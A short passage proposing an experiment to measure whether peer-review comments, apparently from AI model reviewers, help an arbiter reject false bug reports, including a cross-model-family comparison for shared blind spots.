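Researchers could measure what peer review adds by mixing false bug reports with real ones and giving the same set to an arbiter with and without the reviewers' comments. If the arbiter accepted fewer false reports with the comments, and no fewer real ones, the reviews would justify the tokens they use. Repeating the test with reviewers from another model family would show how much less the reviews help when the author and reviewers miss the same errors.
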